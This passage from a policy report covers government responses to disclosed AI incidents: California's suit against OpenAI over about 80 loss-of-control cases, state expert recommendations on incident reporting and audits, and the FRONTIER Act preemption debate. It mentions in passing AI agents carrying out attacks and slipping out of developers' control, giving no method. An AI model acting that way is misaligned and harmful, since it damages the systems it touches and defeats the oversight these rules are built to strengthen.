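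The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the companies and the state have no shared definition of losing control, and many of the cases may have been trivial. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an authority with legal powers received little more than the total and what anyone could read on OpenAI's website.

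Other developers are also under scrutiny. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The European Commission requested information in August, the month its powers began. Legislators have also used the disclosures. California's Senate heard from a METR employee in October, and documents tabled in Australia's parliament showed when OpenAI had logged the Medicare case.

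Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the US Congress in November and have promised, but not yet begun, many investigations of technology companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, quote Senator Ed Markey's remark that Congress will need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

California's response shows most clearly that disclosures can change policy. Newsom's September order followed reports of the agents' attacks, several of which became public only because a company voluntarily disclosed them. On 18 November, the experts he appointed recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*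 lists further proposals, including a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

Together these proposals would fix most of the problems described above. A state standard would treat developers A and B alike, and a wider definition of an incident would cover the Hugging Face attack. But they are only recommendations, and Newsom is about to leave office.

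All of this official activity either followed an incident or prepared for future rules. None of it began with a worrying test result in a system card, though regulators may have read the cards and asked questions privately. System cards are meant to warn of danger in advance, but so far they have been most useful to regulators after an incident, as a record of what the company knew and said.

### The federal bill

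Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would bring much of the state template into federal law. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting.

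The argument is mostly about the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision had not appeared by the end of November.

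Industry wants a single rule. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said at a debate in December that differing state requirements and definitions burden small businesses in particular. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah with his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both statements.

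Schruers' complaint is weaker for these laws than for AI rules in general. The laws apply to a few very large companies, and the three states require nearly the same documents. A developer could meet all three incident deadlines by following the shortest. A single federal form would still help readers, because it could require every developer to count the same events in the same way, which no state law yet does.

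According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped in September for a November committee hearing and possibly a December floor vote on a combined package. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
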